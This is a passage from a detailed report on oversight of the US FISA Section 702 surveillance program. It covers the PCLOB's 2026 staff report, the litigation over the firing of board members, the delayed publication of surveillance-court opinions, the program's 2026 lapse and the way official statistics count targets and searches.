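These figures show that analysts use the program constantly. But they count an article the same way whether Section 702 provided its main finding or a minor detail, and they don't show whether another source could have supplied the information.

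The report's examples are more informative. In one, Section 702 information helped foreign police arrest people who were planning an Islamic State-inspired attack on a high-profile concert in Europe. In another, from 2023, the FBI stopped an American who had picked out infrastructure sites to attack. Agents had first identified him and searched for him in the Section 702 data less than a month earlier. The second case directly supports the claim that U.S. person queries can save lives. But most of the counterterrorism examples came from short summaries that ODNI supplied in February 2026. The staff wrote that they had seen operations in which the program provided unique value, but unlike the board's 2014 report on phone records, the public text does not compare each case with other methods.

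In every six-month period between June 2021 and November 2024, the NSA's rate of compliance with the targeting rules was at least 99.82 per cent, and the FBI's was at least 99.96 per cent. Reviewers calculate these rates from the number of known incidents divided by the average number of selectors under surveillance. The incidents include late notifications and faulty paperwork as well as wrong targets, so the rates cannot be compared with the 0.4 per cent error rate in the 2014 report.

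A low incident rate can still mean many incidents. The government had 349,823 targets in 2025. If each had used only one selector, an incident rate of 0.18 per cent would have meant about 630 incidents in six months.

The FBI's U.S. person queries had a compliance rate of 98.66 per cent in the first year after RISAA. At the volume of searches in 2025, that would leave about 100 improper searches a year. The compliance rate is better evidence than earlier figures because auditors checked every search that the FBI had identified as a U.S. person query, whereas previously they had sampled twenty or thirty field offices. The audit still relied on the FBI to identify those queries, and *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, notes that officials did not originally treat use of one filtering tool as a separate search.

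From December 2023 to May 2024, 5.29 per cent of the FBI's searches in the sampled offices broke the rules, but without one analyst's mistakes the figure would have been 1.61 per cent. The staff concluded that such swings made valid comparisons with earlier years difficult.

The FBI's U.S. person queries fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. The staff welcomed the fall as a sign that agents were making fewer unnecessary searches. They also warned that the paperwork, repeated audits and fear of punishment might be deterring agents from justified searches, which could let a threat go unnoticed. The Justice Department had suggested these explanations. The worry is reasonable, but the published evidence for it is thin, because neither the department nor the FBI had studied the matter systematically and the inspector general's witnesses relied mainly on anecdotes.

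Searches for political, media and religious figures or organisations rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, and searches run in batches rose from 673 to 3,486. Both kinds had caused some of the worst trouble before 2023. The FBI told the staff that it had not formally examined either increase, and suggested that operational needs and growing familiarity with the rules might explain them. The staff reported few violations among the political, media and religious searches, based on one year of data, and treated the growth in batch searches as a gain in efficiency.

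The staff also had to rely on the government's word on a disputed part of RISAA. Congress had expanded the definition of which companies must help with Section 702 collection, and critics feared that it could reach ordinary small businesses. The Justice Department had promised to apply the new definition only to the kind of technology company that the surveillance court had placed outside the old one in 2022. According to the PCLOB report, the department told the staff that it was keeping this promise, but the public version of the report includes no independent check.

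### How much weight the 2026 report deserves

Senator Wyden, who had warned about secret law before 2013, told Nextgov that Trump had illegally fired the other members and that the remaining member, a former Trump appointee, had called for more warrantless spying on Americans. "No one should fall for it," he said. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that the board behind the report was neither multi-member nor independent, and that the report should not be taken seriously. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report", after Williams's first name.

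The board replied that its professional staff were publishing reports under rules the board had adopted in October 2024, when it had a quorum. Those rules set out what the agency may do when it has too few members and no chair. Members from both parties were in office when the board adopted them, so the reply is a fair answer to the charge that the staff had no authority to publish, but not to the complaint about independence.

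Wyden's description of the report is too harsh. The staff praised the new limits on searches, and other bodies support their main finding on compliance. The surveillance court wrote in March 2025 that the FBI seemed to be improving, and the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that October that the FBI no longer appeared to be making improper searches on the scale of a few years earlier. A post on the Volokh Conspiracy said the report would reassure members of Congress who wanted to know whether the administration was carrying out the 2024 reforms in good faith.

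The 2026 report's main weakness is that nobody with the same access could publish a disagreement. In 2023 both sides had seen the same files and published their views. If the majority had exaggerated the FBI's failures, Williams and DiZinno could have said so, and the majority could have challenged their claims about value. In 2026 a Democratic member might have pressed the FBI on why searches for politicians and journalists had more than tripled, or asked for proof that the Justice Department was keeping its promise about companies. Outsiders cannot tell whether the classified version deals with these questions.

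### How the board lost its members

The board needs three members for a quorum and had gone without one before. It had no members for years until 2012. It lost its quorum again in early 2017, as members resigned or their terms ended, and did not regain it until October 2018. Congress renewed Section 702 during that gap, in January 2018, so the board could not issue a new report to inform the debate. The board also lacked a quorum from mid-2021 to February 2022. Each time, presidents and the Senate were slow to fill empty seats.

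The loss in January 2025 was different because the president caused it directly. On 21 January, the day after Trump's second inauguration, a White House personnel official emailed Felten and LeBlanc telling them to resign within two days or lose their posts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. They refused, and the White House dismissed them. It also removed Franklin, the third Democrat. Since one seat was already vacant, only Williams remained.

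Felten and LeBlanc sued on 24 February, arguing that the firings were meant to deny the board a quorum and to keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated privacy. Franklin did not join the suit (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025).

### *LeBlanc v. PCLOB*

The board's governing law does not specify whether a president may fire members before their terms end, but the law's history supports the two plaintiffs' case. Congress first placed the board inside the White House, with members who served at the president's pleasure. One of them, Lanny Davis, resigned in 2007 after White House officials heavily edited the board's first report. That year, Congress rebuilt the board as an independent agency and removed the provision that members served at the president's pleasure.

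Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Felten and LeBlanc on 21 May 2025. He held that Congress had created an independent body and protected its members from dismissal without cause, even though the law did not expressly say so. He ordered the board to treat both men as members.

The government appealed, and on 1 July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended Walton's order. The judges thought the government would probably win, because the president can normally remove senior officials of this kind at will unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and they found no clear provision here. They also followed a recent Supreme Court order in the case of Gwynne Wilcox, a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board. In that case, the Supreme Court found more potential harm in letting a removed official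 keep exercising power than in keeping a wrongly removed one out of office.

Both sides then filed arguments on the appeal itself. The Justice Department called it implausible that Congress would have limited the removal of board members in 2007 without saying so clearly, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). Wyden and ten other members of Congress filed a brief supporting the dismissed members (Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Leads 11 Members of Congress Urging Appeals Court to Uphold Independence* (2025)), as did Peter Swire, one of the five outside advisers who reviewed surveillance for Obama in 2013 (Swire (2025), in *Brief of Peter Swire as Amicus Curiae Supporting Plaintiffs-Appellees*). In October 2025 the court paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about the firing of a member of the Federal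 Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law.

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Slaughter* that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal, overruling the 1935 precedent that had allowed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling was based on the commission's executive power. The commission writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. The justices did not define the outer limits of executive power or decide whether other officials could have protection.

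*Slaughter* therefore does not decide LeBlanc's case. The oversight board investigates, advises and publishes. It does not issue binding rules, judge cases or punish anyone, so its members can argue that they exercise little or none of the power that concerned the justices. But they must first show that Congress protected them from dismissal, and the appeals court has already indicated that it is unconvinced. Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter* reports that the Supreme Court passed up a chance to clarify *Slaughter* in October 2026, when it declined to hear Wilcox's challenge to her own dismissal.

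The appeal was still undecided in mid-November 2026, when James (2026) urged the judges to side with the dismissed members in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. A win alone would no longer restore the board. Under Walton's order, Felten could have stayed until 29 January 2026 at the latest, and only LeBlanc's term is still running, until January 2028. LeBlanc and one other member would still be one short of a quorum.

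### Why Europe relied on the board

European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. The Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, has twice struck down agreements that let companies send data to the United States. The first ruling, in 2015, followed Snowden's disclosures. In its 2020 ruling, the court objected that Section 702 lacked sufficient limits and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge American surveillance.

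President Biden responded in October 2022 with an executive order that required surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, listed twelve permitted purposes, and set up a special court for complaints from abroad. European officials could not see the classified records that would show whether the agencies obeyed the order, but the oversight board could. In the order, Biden asked the board to review the agencies' new procedures and to check each year how they handled complaints, and he told the Attorney General to consult it when choosing the court's judges. The European Commission cited this oversight when it approved a new agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023.

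The removals weakened that part of the arrangement. Within days, a coalition of civil liberties groups warned in a letter published by the Brennan Center (2025) that the framework was now more likely to fail in a European court. The board published its review of the agencies' procedures in September 2025, but by then it had only one member.

That same month, the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, rejected the first legal challenge to the framework, brought by Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament. The court judged the Commission's decision on the facts and law of July 2023, when the oversight board still had all five members, so the removals could not affect the result. It added that the Commission must keep monitoring American law and can suspend or repeal its approval if protections weaken. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025.

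## What do the surveillance court's published opinions show, and who decides when they appear?

The surveillance court reviews the use of Section 702 every year, whether or not the oversight board has enough members to act. Its judges write an opinion approving or rejecting the next certification, and often describe which rules the agencies have broken. Some of the worst failures in the program's history became public through these opinions. But the executive branch decides what to black out and, in practice, when to publish. In early December 2026 it was still withholding an opinion that the Attorney General had committed to release by mid-September.

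### The duty to publish

Before 2015 the court could choose to publish its opinions, and sometimes did, according to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, a guide by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Since then, the USA FREEDOM Act has required the executive branch to publish any decision, order or opinion that includes "a significant construction or interpretation of any provision of law". The requirement, now section 1872 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, also applies to the Court of Review, which hears appeals from the surveillance court. An order to tap one suspected spy's phone normally raises no new legal question, so it stays secret. A ruling on what counts as a search of Section 702 data would have to be published.

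The Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the Attorney General, conducts a declassification review of each qualifying opinion and must then publish as much of it as practicable. A redacted version satisfies this requirement. Before releasing an opinion from March 2025, the Director's office (ODNI) asked the Justice Department, the FBI, the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center what had to stay secret. It released the legal analysis and redacted mainly details of targets, techniques and technology. ODNI said it had checked that no redaction hid lawbreaking or embarrassment. The statute gives the judges no part in choosing the redactions, although they know what the redacted passages say.

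The director can also waive publication to protect national security or intelligence sources and methods. The Attorney General must then write a public summary of the legal interpretation and state that it is not part of the court's opinion. The summary at least tells the public that a significant ruling exists, but it comes from the head of the department that argues the government's side before the court.

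The 2015 law set no time limit. Congress added one in section 7 of the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024), or RISAA, which requires officials to finish the review "not later than 180 days after the commencement of such review". The act sets no date by which a review must begin, so officials can take more than 180 days from the day the court issues the opinion, which is when press reports and senators usually start counting. It provides no penalty for missing the deadline.

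Some members of Congress see the opinions much sooner, because the Justice Department must give the intelligence and judiciary committees a classified copy of any significant opinion within 45 days. But members can't discuss the secret contents in public, and Wyden faced the same restriction before 2013.

### Outside advocates in a secret court

The USA FREEDOM Act created a panel of outside advocates, as the oversight board had recommended. These amici curiae ("friends of the court") are security-cleared lawyers and other experts whom the court can call on for advice. The court must appoint one when a case raises a novel or significant legal question, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. An amicus does not represent the people under surveillance and cannot appeal if the government wins.

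The amici have changed at least one important rule. In 2018 they argued that FBI agents who searched for an American should have to write down why they expected the search to produce intelligence before reading the messages it found. Judge James Boasberg agreed. The government appealed, lost on a related requirement to record which searches used Americans' details, and then accepted written justifications. In RISAA, Congress went further and required agents to write the justification before running the search.

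RISAA also extended the use of amici. The court must now appoint at least one for each yearly review of Section 702, unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. That person should, where practicable, know both privacy law and intelligence collection. But the law also limits amici to the issues the court identifies, so an amicus who notices a different problem has no clear right to raise it. In the 2025 review, the court asked its amici how the government's legal arguments for a separate certification on drug trafficking would affect the rules for the rest of the program.

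Another provision lets the leaders of both parties in Congress and the senior members of the intelligence and judiciary committees attend any court proceeding or send up to two staff members. This could matter more than the amici's role, since these observers answer to voters and choose for themselves what to pay attention to. They must still keep what they hear secret.

### Failed attempts to win a right of access

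The public has a constitutional right to attend criminal trials and read many court records. Civil liberties groups have tried for years to extend that right to the surveillance court's opinions. The American Civil Liberties Union asked the court in 2007 for rulings on the Bush administration's wiretapping, and Judge John Bates refused. He reasoned that the right depends partly on a tradition of openness, which this court had never had. He also thought judges were poorly placed to second-guess the executive branch about what was safe to release.

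The ACLU and a Yale Law School clinic tried again in 2013, asking for opinions on bulk collection. The judges took more than four years to decide whether the groups were entitled to ask. In a separate case, the ACLU requested significant opinions written between September 2001 and the passage of the USA FREEDOM Act. In 2020, both the surveillance court and the Court of Review ruled that they had no jurisdiction over the request. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2021. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissented, writing that the case raised questions of "grave national importance".

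The remaining route is the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a document from an agency and sue if the agency refuses or doesn't respond. These suits have led to releases, especially when an agency was already under political pressure to publish. But judges usually defer to the government about what is properly classified, so a suit is more likely to make officials process a document than to overturn their redactions.

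### Domestic emails in the 2011 opinion

Judge Bates issued the best-known Section 702 opinion on 3 October 2011. It concerned upstream collection from the internet's main cables. The court had approved this method since 2008 on the understanding that the NSA received individual messages to, from or about a target. In May 2011 the government told the court that this understanding was incorrect.

Internet traffic often travels in bundles. When someone opened a webmail inbox, for example, a single transmission might carry several emails. If one contained a target's address, the NSA's equipment could collect the whole bundle, including emails between two Americans in the United States that had nothing to do with the target. The law forbids the government from knowingly collecting such domestic messages.

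After checking a random sample of 50,440 transmissions by hand, the NSA estimated that upstream collection brought in as many as 56,000 wholly domestic communications a year. Up to 10,000 of them came from bundles, and up to 46,000 were single messages that merely mentioned a target's address. The total was roughly 0.2 per cent of the about 26.5 million upstream transmissions the agency collected each year. Bates considered tens of thousands of protected messages a very large number, whatever the percentage. He ruled that the NSA's rules for handling the bundles violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

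Bates added in a footnote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection program. No official had told the public about any of these misrepresentations. The NSA then agreed to separate the riskiest bundles, restrict access to them and delete upstream data after two years instead of five. Bates approved the program again on 30 November.

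The public learned of the ruling in stages. In July 2012, ODNI let Wyden state that the court had at least once found some Section 702 collection unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation sued the next month to obtain the opinion. The government released it on 21 August 2013, eleven weeks after the first Snowden article and 688 days after Bates signed it.

### The 2017 opinion and the end of "abouts" collection

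The 2011 settlement barred the NSA from searching upstream data with terms linked to U.S. persons, because the data contained so many irrelevant messages. The oversight board described this ban in its 2014 report. In October 2016 the government told the court that analysts had been violating the ban much more often than officials had disclosed.

Judge Rosemary Collyer blamed the late disclosure on an institutional "lack of candor" and called the searches a very serious Fourth Amendment issue. She postponed her decision on the yearly certification while the NSA looked for the causes, which included human error and the design of its search systems. The agency could not assure her that it had fixed the problem. In March 2017 it offered to stop "abouts" collection and to delete most of the upstream data it held. Collyer approved the new arrangement on 26 April, and the government published her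 99-page opinion on 11 May.

The NSA had already announced the end of "abouts" collection in late April. The opinion revealed the months of pressure that led up to that announcement, and Collyer's criticism of the agency for its lack of candour. It also revealed that the FBI had given private contractors much more access to raw surveillance data than their work required.

In 2014 the oversight board said "abouts" collection came close to the constitutional limit, but it did not ask the NSA to stop. The agency later gave up the practice to get the court's approval for the whole program, which Collyer could have withheld.

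### Improper FBI searches

The court's later opinions are the main reason the FBI's searches for Americans became a political issue. In October 2018 Judge Boasberg issued a 138-page ruling that The Intercept (2019) described as finding possible violations of the rights of millions of Americans, including the FBI's own agents and informants. In March 2017, for example, the bureau searched for more than 70,000 identifiers of people with access to its buildings and computer systems, against its lawyers' advice. The government published the ruling a year later, after it lost its appeal and the court approved new procedures.

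On 19 May 2023, the government published an opinion by Judge Rudolph Contreras dated 21 April 2022. It disclosed more than 278,000 improper FBI searches over several years. One analyst had run a batch search on over 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, claiming that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign. Reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had enough connection to foreign activity to justify a search. The FBI had also searched for 133 people arrested during the protests of summer 2020.

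The yearly statistics count searches, so they could not have shown whether these people were suspected spies or campaign donors. Contreras approved the program for another year because the FBI had recently changed its systems and rules. He warned that if the changes failed, the court might have to limit how many FBI employees could see the data.

These opinions are weak as evidence because in each case the judge learned of the violations from the government, often months or years after they began. The court has no investigators of its own, so it will miss a violation that the agencies or the Justice Department's reviewers fail to notice or report. The court does add a judge who can demand explanations, put them on record and refuse to approve the program.

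### How long publication took

| Opinion issued | Published | Days | Main disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2011 | 21 August 2013 | 688 | Tens of thousands of domestic messages a year |
| 26 April 2017 | 11 May 2017 | 15 | Forbidden NSA searches and the end of "abouts" collection |
| 18 October 2018 | 8 October 2019 | 355 | Large improper FBI searches |
| 21 April 2022 | 19 May 2023 | 393 | More than 278,000 improper FBI searches |
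| January 2025 | 11 July 2025 | 161–191 | Refusal of a surveillance technique |
| 18 March 2025 | 12 September 2025 | 178 | Signs of better FBI compliance |
| 17 March 2026 | Still secret on 4 December 2026 | 262 so far | Reportedly, search tools that bypassed the rules |

In 2017, agencies cleared a long and highly technical opinion in 15 days, which shows that they can move quickly when they want to. By the time it was released, the NSA had announced that it was ending the practice at issue, so the agencies could disclose the problem along with a remedy. The 2018 dispute was before the Court of Review for part of the year that followed, which explains some but not all of the delay.

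The 180-day limit seems to have helped at first. Both of the 2025 opinions in the table came out after roughly six months, the March one two days before its 180th day. The March opinion was fairly favorable to the government, since the court found that the FBI's reforms seemed to be working. But in the January opinion, ODNI announced, the court refused to let the government use a surveillance technique that did not meet FISA's requirements. Officials have therefore met or nearly met the deadline even for a ruling against them, which makes the 2026 delay harder to attribute to routine slowness.

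### The withheld opinion of March 2026

On 17 March 2026 a judge of the surveillance court approved Section 702 collection for another year but objected to tools that analysts used to sort through the data. The public knows this because *The New York Times* reported on 9 April on unclassified talking points it had obtained, which the administration had sent to members of Congress. The American Prospect (2026), a political magazine, gives the fullest account of the problem.

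The filter tools apparently let FBI agents search for Americans without the approval, written justification and record that RISAA requires for each such search. An agent could start with messages already pulled from the main collection, then choose from lists of people, including Americans, who had been in touch with foreign targets. The agencies had not treated such a choice as a new search, so it was also left out of the published count. According to the *Times*, the judge ordered the agencies to re-engineer the tools to comply with the rules on searches for Americans.

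Outsiders disagree less about the legal point than about how much harm followed. The Brennan Center argued that any abuse through the tools had probably gone undetected, and Demand Progress, a campaign group, argued that the government had kept no audit trail. If so, even a full investigation might never establish whom agents looked up. But Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center acknowledged that it was still unclear how analysts picked out particular Americans. The ruling might describe widespread misuse, or mainly a misreading of the word "query" that harmed few people. The published opinions of 2018 and 2022 let readers judge such questions for themselves.

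Wyden tried to get the opinion released before Congress voted on renewing Section 702. In late April he proposed attaching an expedited declassification review to a short extension of the law, but Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected. As a compromise, Cotton and the committee's senior Democrat, Mark Warner, agreed to ask the executive branch for the opinion within 15 days (The Intercept, 2026). They wrote in their letter that a declassification review was already under way (*Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, 2026).

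The administration did not release the opinion by 15 May, the date the senators had requested, and Wyden complained about this in *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*. In June he left a classified description of the ruling in the Senate's secure reading room and urged his colleagues to read it before they voted. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General and later Attorney General, had told lawmakers that he would declassify the opinion by the legal deadline. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that this deadline, the 180th day, also passed without a release on 13 September.

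On 26 October Wyden and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, accused the administration of breaking the law. Starks (2026), in *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law*, reported that ODNI and the Justice Department did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Warner's office said that neither Tulsi Gabbard nor Bill Pulte, who had led ODNI earlier in the year, had responded to the committee's request, and that Warner expected their successor, Jay Clayton, to release the opinion. The two senators gave Clayton and Blanche until 6 November to explain the delay and name the officials responsible, according to *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026), a VPNLab.io article that draws on *WIRED* reporting. When those reports appeared, the government had not publicly explained the delay.

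The government's best legal defence would be that the 180 days run from the start of the review, not from the date of the opinion. That could have extended the deadline a little, but if the review was under way when Cotton and Warner wrote on 1 May, the limit still expired no later than 28 October. The argument would also be hard to reconcile with the government's own public documents, in which, as the VPNLab.io article notes, it promises a review for release "within 180 days of issuance". The government could lawfully withhold the opinion under a waiver, but a waiver requires a public summary, and Starks mentions none when describing the dispute.

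EPIC requested the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act in October and sued ODNI on 24 November for failing to respond. A judge could order the agency to process the request, though probably not before Congress next votes on Section 702.

Congress has stronger options than a letter. It can pass a law ordering the release of a particular document. The House intelligence committee can also vote to disclose classified information in the public interest under House rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* explains. The president then has five days to object, after which the committee can refer the matter to the full House. These powers depend on a majority that wants to use them, and a single senator can block a quick vote, as Cotton did in April.

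The March opinion may not be the only relevant secret. Schneier's *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (2026) quotes part of a speech in which Wyden described "another example of secret law" under Section 702 that several administrations had refused to declassify. Some reporters assumed he meant the ruling on filter tools, but Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said he meant a different classified opinion. Wyden's 2011 warning proved accurate, so this one deserves some weight, but outsiders again cannot tell what it concerns.

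### Collection after the law lapsed

Section 702 was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026, when Congress's last extension of the original 20 April expiry date ran out. Collection continued, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) attributes to a transition clause in the 2008 law that keeps existing orders and directives in force until their own expiry dates. The Brennan Center calculates that the certification the court approved in March lasts until 17 March 2027.

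The rules for the program still apply in the meantime, and the court still supervises it. Companies must keep handing over messages, and the law still protects them from lawsuits for doing so. Some commentators thought a company might refuse now that the statute had expired. A company that did so would probably lose, because the surveillance court enforced a directive under similar transition language in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law had expired. The publication duty is in a different part of FISA and did not lapse.

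The Justice Department warned Congress in 2024 that new certifications were no substitute for renewing the law, and that even a short lapse would create "tremendous uncertainty and risk". The secret March ruling has mattered more since the lapse, as the program now depends on a court approval whose reasoning the public cannot read. EPIC calls the court's order the only legal document keeping the program alive, which slightly overstates its role, because the order would have no force without the transition clause.

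Once the certification expires, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. It will have to show probable cause that the person is a foreign power or an agent of one, such as a spy or a member of a terrorist group. The program had almost 350,000 targets in 2025, so the agencies could not keep it near its present size. In June, Cotton and Grassley, who chaired the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, asked the administration to work out which targets it might lose, look for other lawful ways to monitor them and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap.

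In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the director of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would put lives at risk. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wanted to act before the new Congress took office. Baratta (2026) wrote in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters hoped to add the renewal to the yearly defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the program.

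More than 25 civil society groups objected on 12 November that adding the renewal of Section 702 to the defence bill during final negotiations would avoid a proper debate. They wanted Congress to require a warrant or other court order before officials search for Americans' messages. The anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal as of 18 November, and that the March order was still unpublished on 4 December. If the renewal goes into the bill before the opinion comes out, members of Congress will vote on the rules for searching Americans' messages without being able to discuss publicly what the court found wrong with the searches.

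## What do the yearly surveillance statistics count, and what do they miss?

The government has published surveillance statistics every year since June 2014. Officials rely on them heavily in the debate over Section 702, because they show a 94 per cent fall in the FBI's searches for Americans between 2022 and 2025. Most of that fall is probably real. But for more than ten years, the FBI could also search for Americans in a way that it did not count, and nobody can now work out how often agents did so.

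### What the government must publish

The Director of National Intelligence released the first figures before any law required them. The USA FREEDOM Act made a yearly report mandatory in 2015, and Congress added to the requirements in 2018 and 2024. ODNI must now publish the number of orders under each main part of FISA and a good-faith estimate of the number of targets. For Section 702, it must also report how often agencies searched the collected data for U.S. persons. It must also publish figures on national security letters and on criminal cases in which prosecutors gave notice that they would use FISA evidence.

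The 2015 law exempted the FBI from reporting its searches, although it searched for Americans far more than the other agencies did. ODNI published the FBI's figures anyway, starting with those for 2021, and RISAA made reporting them compulsory in 2024. Without the voluntary figures, Congress would have debated RISAA with no regular public count of the searches it was trying to control. ODNI also publishes figures on how often NSA reports mention Americans, as the oversight board recommended in 2014.

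Some required statistics reveal little because Congress defined them narrowly. ODNI reports that the FBI opened no criminal investigations based on Section 702 in 2023, 2024 or 2025. That count covers only new cases opened by the bureau's criminal division against U.S. persons whom the bureau does not consider a threat to national security. If agents used Section 702 messages in a case that was already open, the count would not include it.

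### How officials count targets and orders

Suppose the NSA watches a man in Istanbul who uses two email addresses and a phone. ODNI counts three targets until analysts link them to one person, and one target after that. This rule reduces the risk of understating how many people the government is watching. But a company, group or foreign government can also be a target, and it counts as one however many people belong to it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the number of people watched in 2025 was higher or lower than the 349,823 targets counted that year.

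When the surveillance court approves ordinary FISA surveillance of a particular suspect, ODNI counts the approval as one order and each renewal as another. It doesn't count amendments, such as adding an email account the suspect has just opened. It counts orders rather than people, so one order against four people counts as one. On this basis, there were 278 orders in 2025 that required probable cause, covering 606 targets.

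Section 702 works so differently that the number of orders is almost meaningless. ODNI counted three in 2025, one for each of the court's decisions. On 20 February the court refused a new certification on drug trafficking, on 18 March it renewed the three existing certifications together, and on 9 April it approved an amended version of the one on drugs. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which publishes a separate yearly report, counts each certification as an order. By its rule the March decision counts as three, and the year's total would be five if it included the refusal. Both methods are reasonable, but a reader who compared the two reports might think that one office was hiding something.

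The number of court orders for business records can be a very misleading measure of how much the government collects. In 2024 the court issued eight orders, and the government obtained records involving 63,260 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers. In 2025 the court issued only three, but the number of identifiers more than quadrupled, to 268,369. Most people behind those identifiers were presumably not suspects, because the count includes everyone in contact with a target.

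### How officials count searches

The agencies use three different methods to count searches for U.S. persons.

| Agency and data | What it counts | 2025 figure |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, content of messages | Terms approved for searching, even if nobody used them | 7,724, together with the CIA and NCTC |
| CIA and National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), all data | Different terms used | Included above |
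| NSA, metadata only | Every search | 8,328 |
| FBI, all data | Different terms used, from December to November | 7,413 |

Forty FBI searches for the same email address in a year would add one to the bureau's figure, whereas forty NSA metadata searches for that address would add forty to the NSA's. The FBI's figure therefore doesn't show how often agents searched for any one person.

Other rules raise the FBI's figure. One American may account for ten terms, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses. If an agent runs a batch of fifty terms and only one belongs to a U.S. person, the FBI's system counts all fifty. Many of the "persons" are companies. A term can even refer to critical infrastructure, according to the PCLOB staff. So the 7,413 terms certainly did not represent 7,413 individual Americans.

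RISAA requires some reporting on whom the FBI is looking for. In 2025, 3,934 of the search terms concerned a target or subject of an FBI investigation, and agents used 786 mainly to protect the person they were searching for, such as the victim of a cyberattack. At least 2,693 terms were in neither category. Some of these date from December 2024, before the FBI began recording the categories, and others were tests or cases in which the agent was unsure. The published figures do not show how many of the rest concerned people who were neither suspects nor potential victims.

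### The main figures

The number of Section 702 targets rose nearly fourfold, from 89,138 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025. It grew every year except 2020, when the pandemic was probably one reason it didn't. The table gives the figures since 2022, with the change from the year before.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 targets | 246,073 | 268,590 (+9.2%) | 291,824 (+8.7%) | 349,823 (+19.9%) |
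| U.S. person terms, NSA, CIA and NCTC | 4,684 | 3,755 (−19.8%) | 7,845 (+108.9%) | 7,724 (−1.5%) |
| U.S. person terms, FBI | 119,383 | 57,094 (−52.2%) | 5,518 (−90.3%) | 7,413 (+34.3%) |

ODNI gives only general reasons for the growth in targets, such as world events and changes in technology. The new drug certification may have contributed in 2025, but ODNI does not break the total down by certification.

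The FBI receives data only on targets relevant to its own full national-security investigations. These made up 3.67 per cent of all targets in 2024 and 3.02 per cent in 2025, or about 10,700 and 10,600 targets respectively, so the growth in total targets did not give the bureau more to search.

The other agencies' searches have attracted much less attention, although their combined total more than doubled in 2024 and has exceeded the FBI's since. ODNI told the PCLOB staff that most of the increase came from the NSA, which was responding to terrorist threats and cyberattacks on infrastructure. The NSA's lawyers must approve each term before analysts use it to search the content of messages, and the Justice Department reviews every approval afterwards.

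### RISAA's rules for FBI searches

Every search of Section 702 data for foreign intelligence must pass a three-part test. The agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search to avoid bringing up unrelated material. RISAA kept this test and added checks on how the FBI applies it.

RISAA requires written reasons and advance approval for each U.S. person query. An FBI lawyer must also approve when an agent searches several terms as a batch or searches for a religious organisation or its leaders. Political appointees may not take part in approving batch queries, or searches for politicians, journalists or religious figures.

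RISAA also banned searches intended only to find evidence of a crime, except when there is a threat of death or serious injury, or when the government must preserve or hand over evidence. If prosecutors charge someone, for instance, the FBI may have to check whether it holds messages that would help the defence. The FBI ran 1,081 searches under this second exception in 2025, up from 113 in 2024. The increase could explain up to half of the rise in the FBI's total that year, though probably less, because the 1,081 includes repeated search terms and the total does not.

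Congress gave its own members extra protection. If the FBI searches for a member by name, it must generally notify that member and congressional leaders. It needs the member's consent to run the search if the purpose is to prepare a briefing warning the member about foreign spies.

Agents who break the rules deliberately or recklessly face an internal investigation and immediately lose access to FISA data until the investigation ends. Careless agents face penalties that grow with each mistake, from retraining to reassignment.

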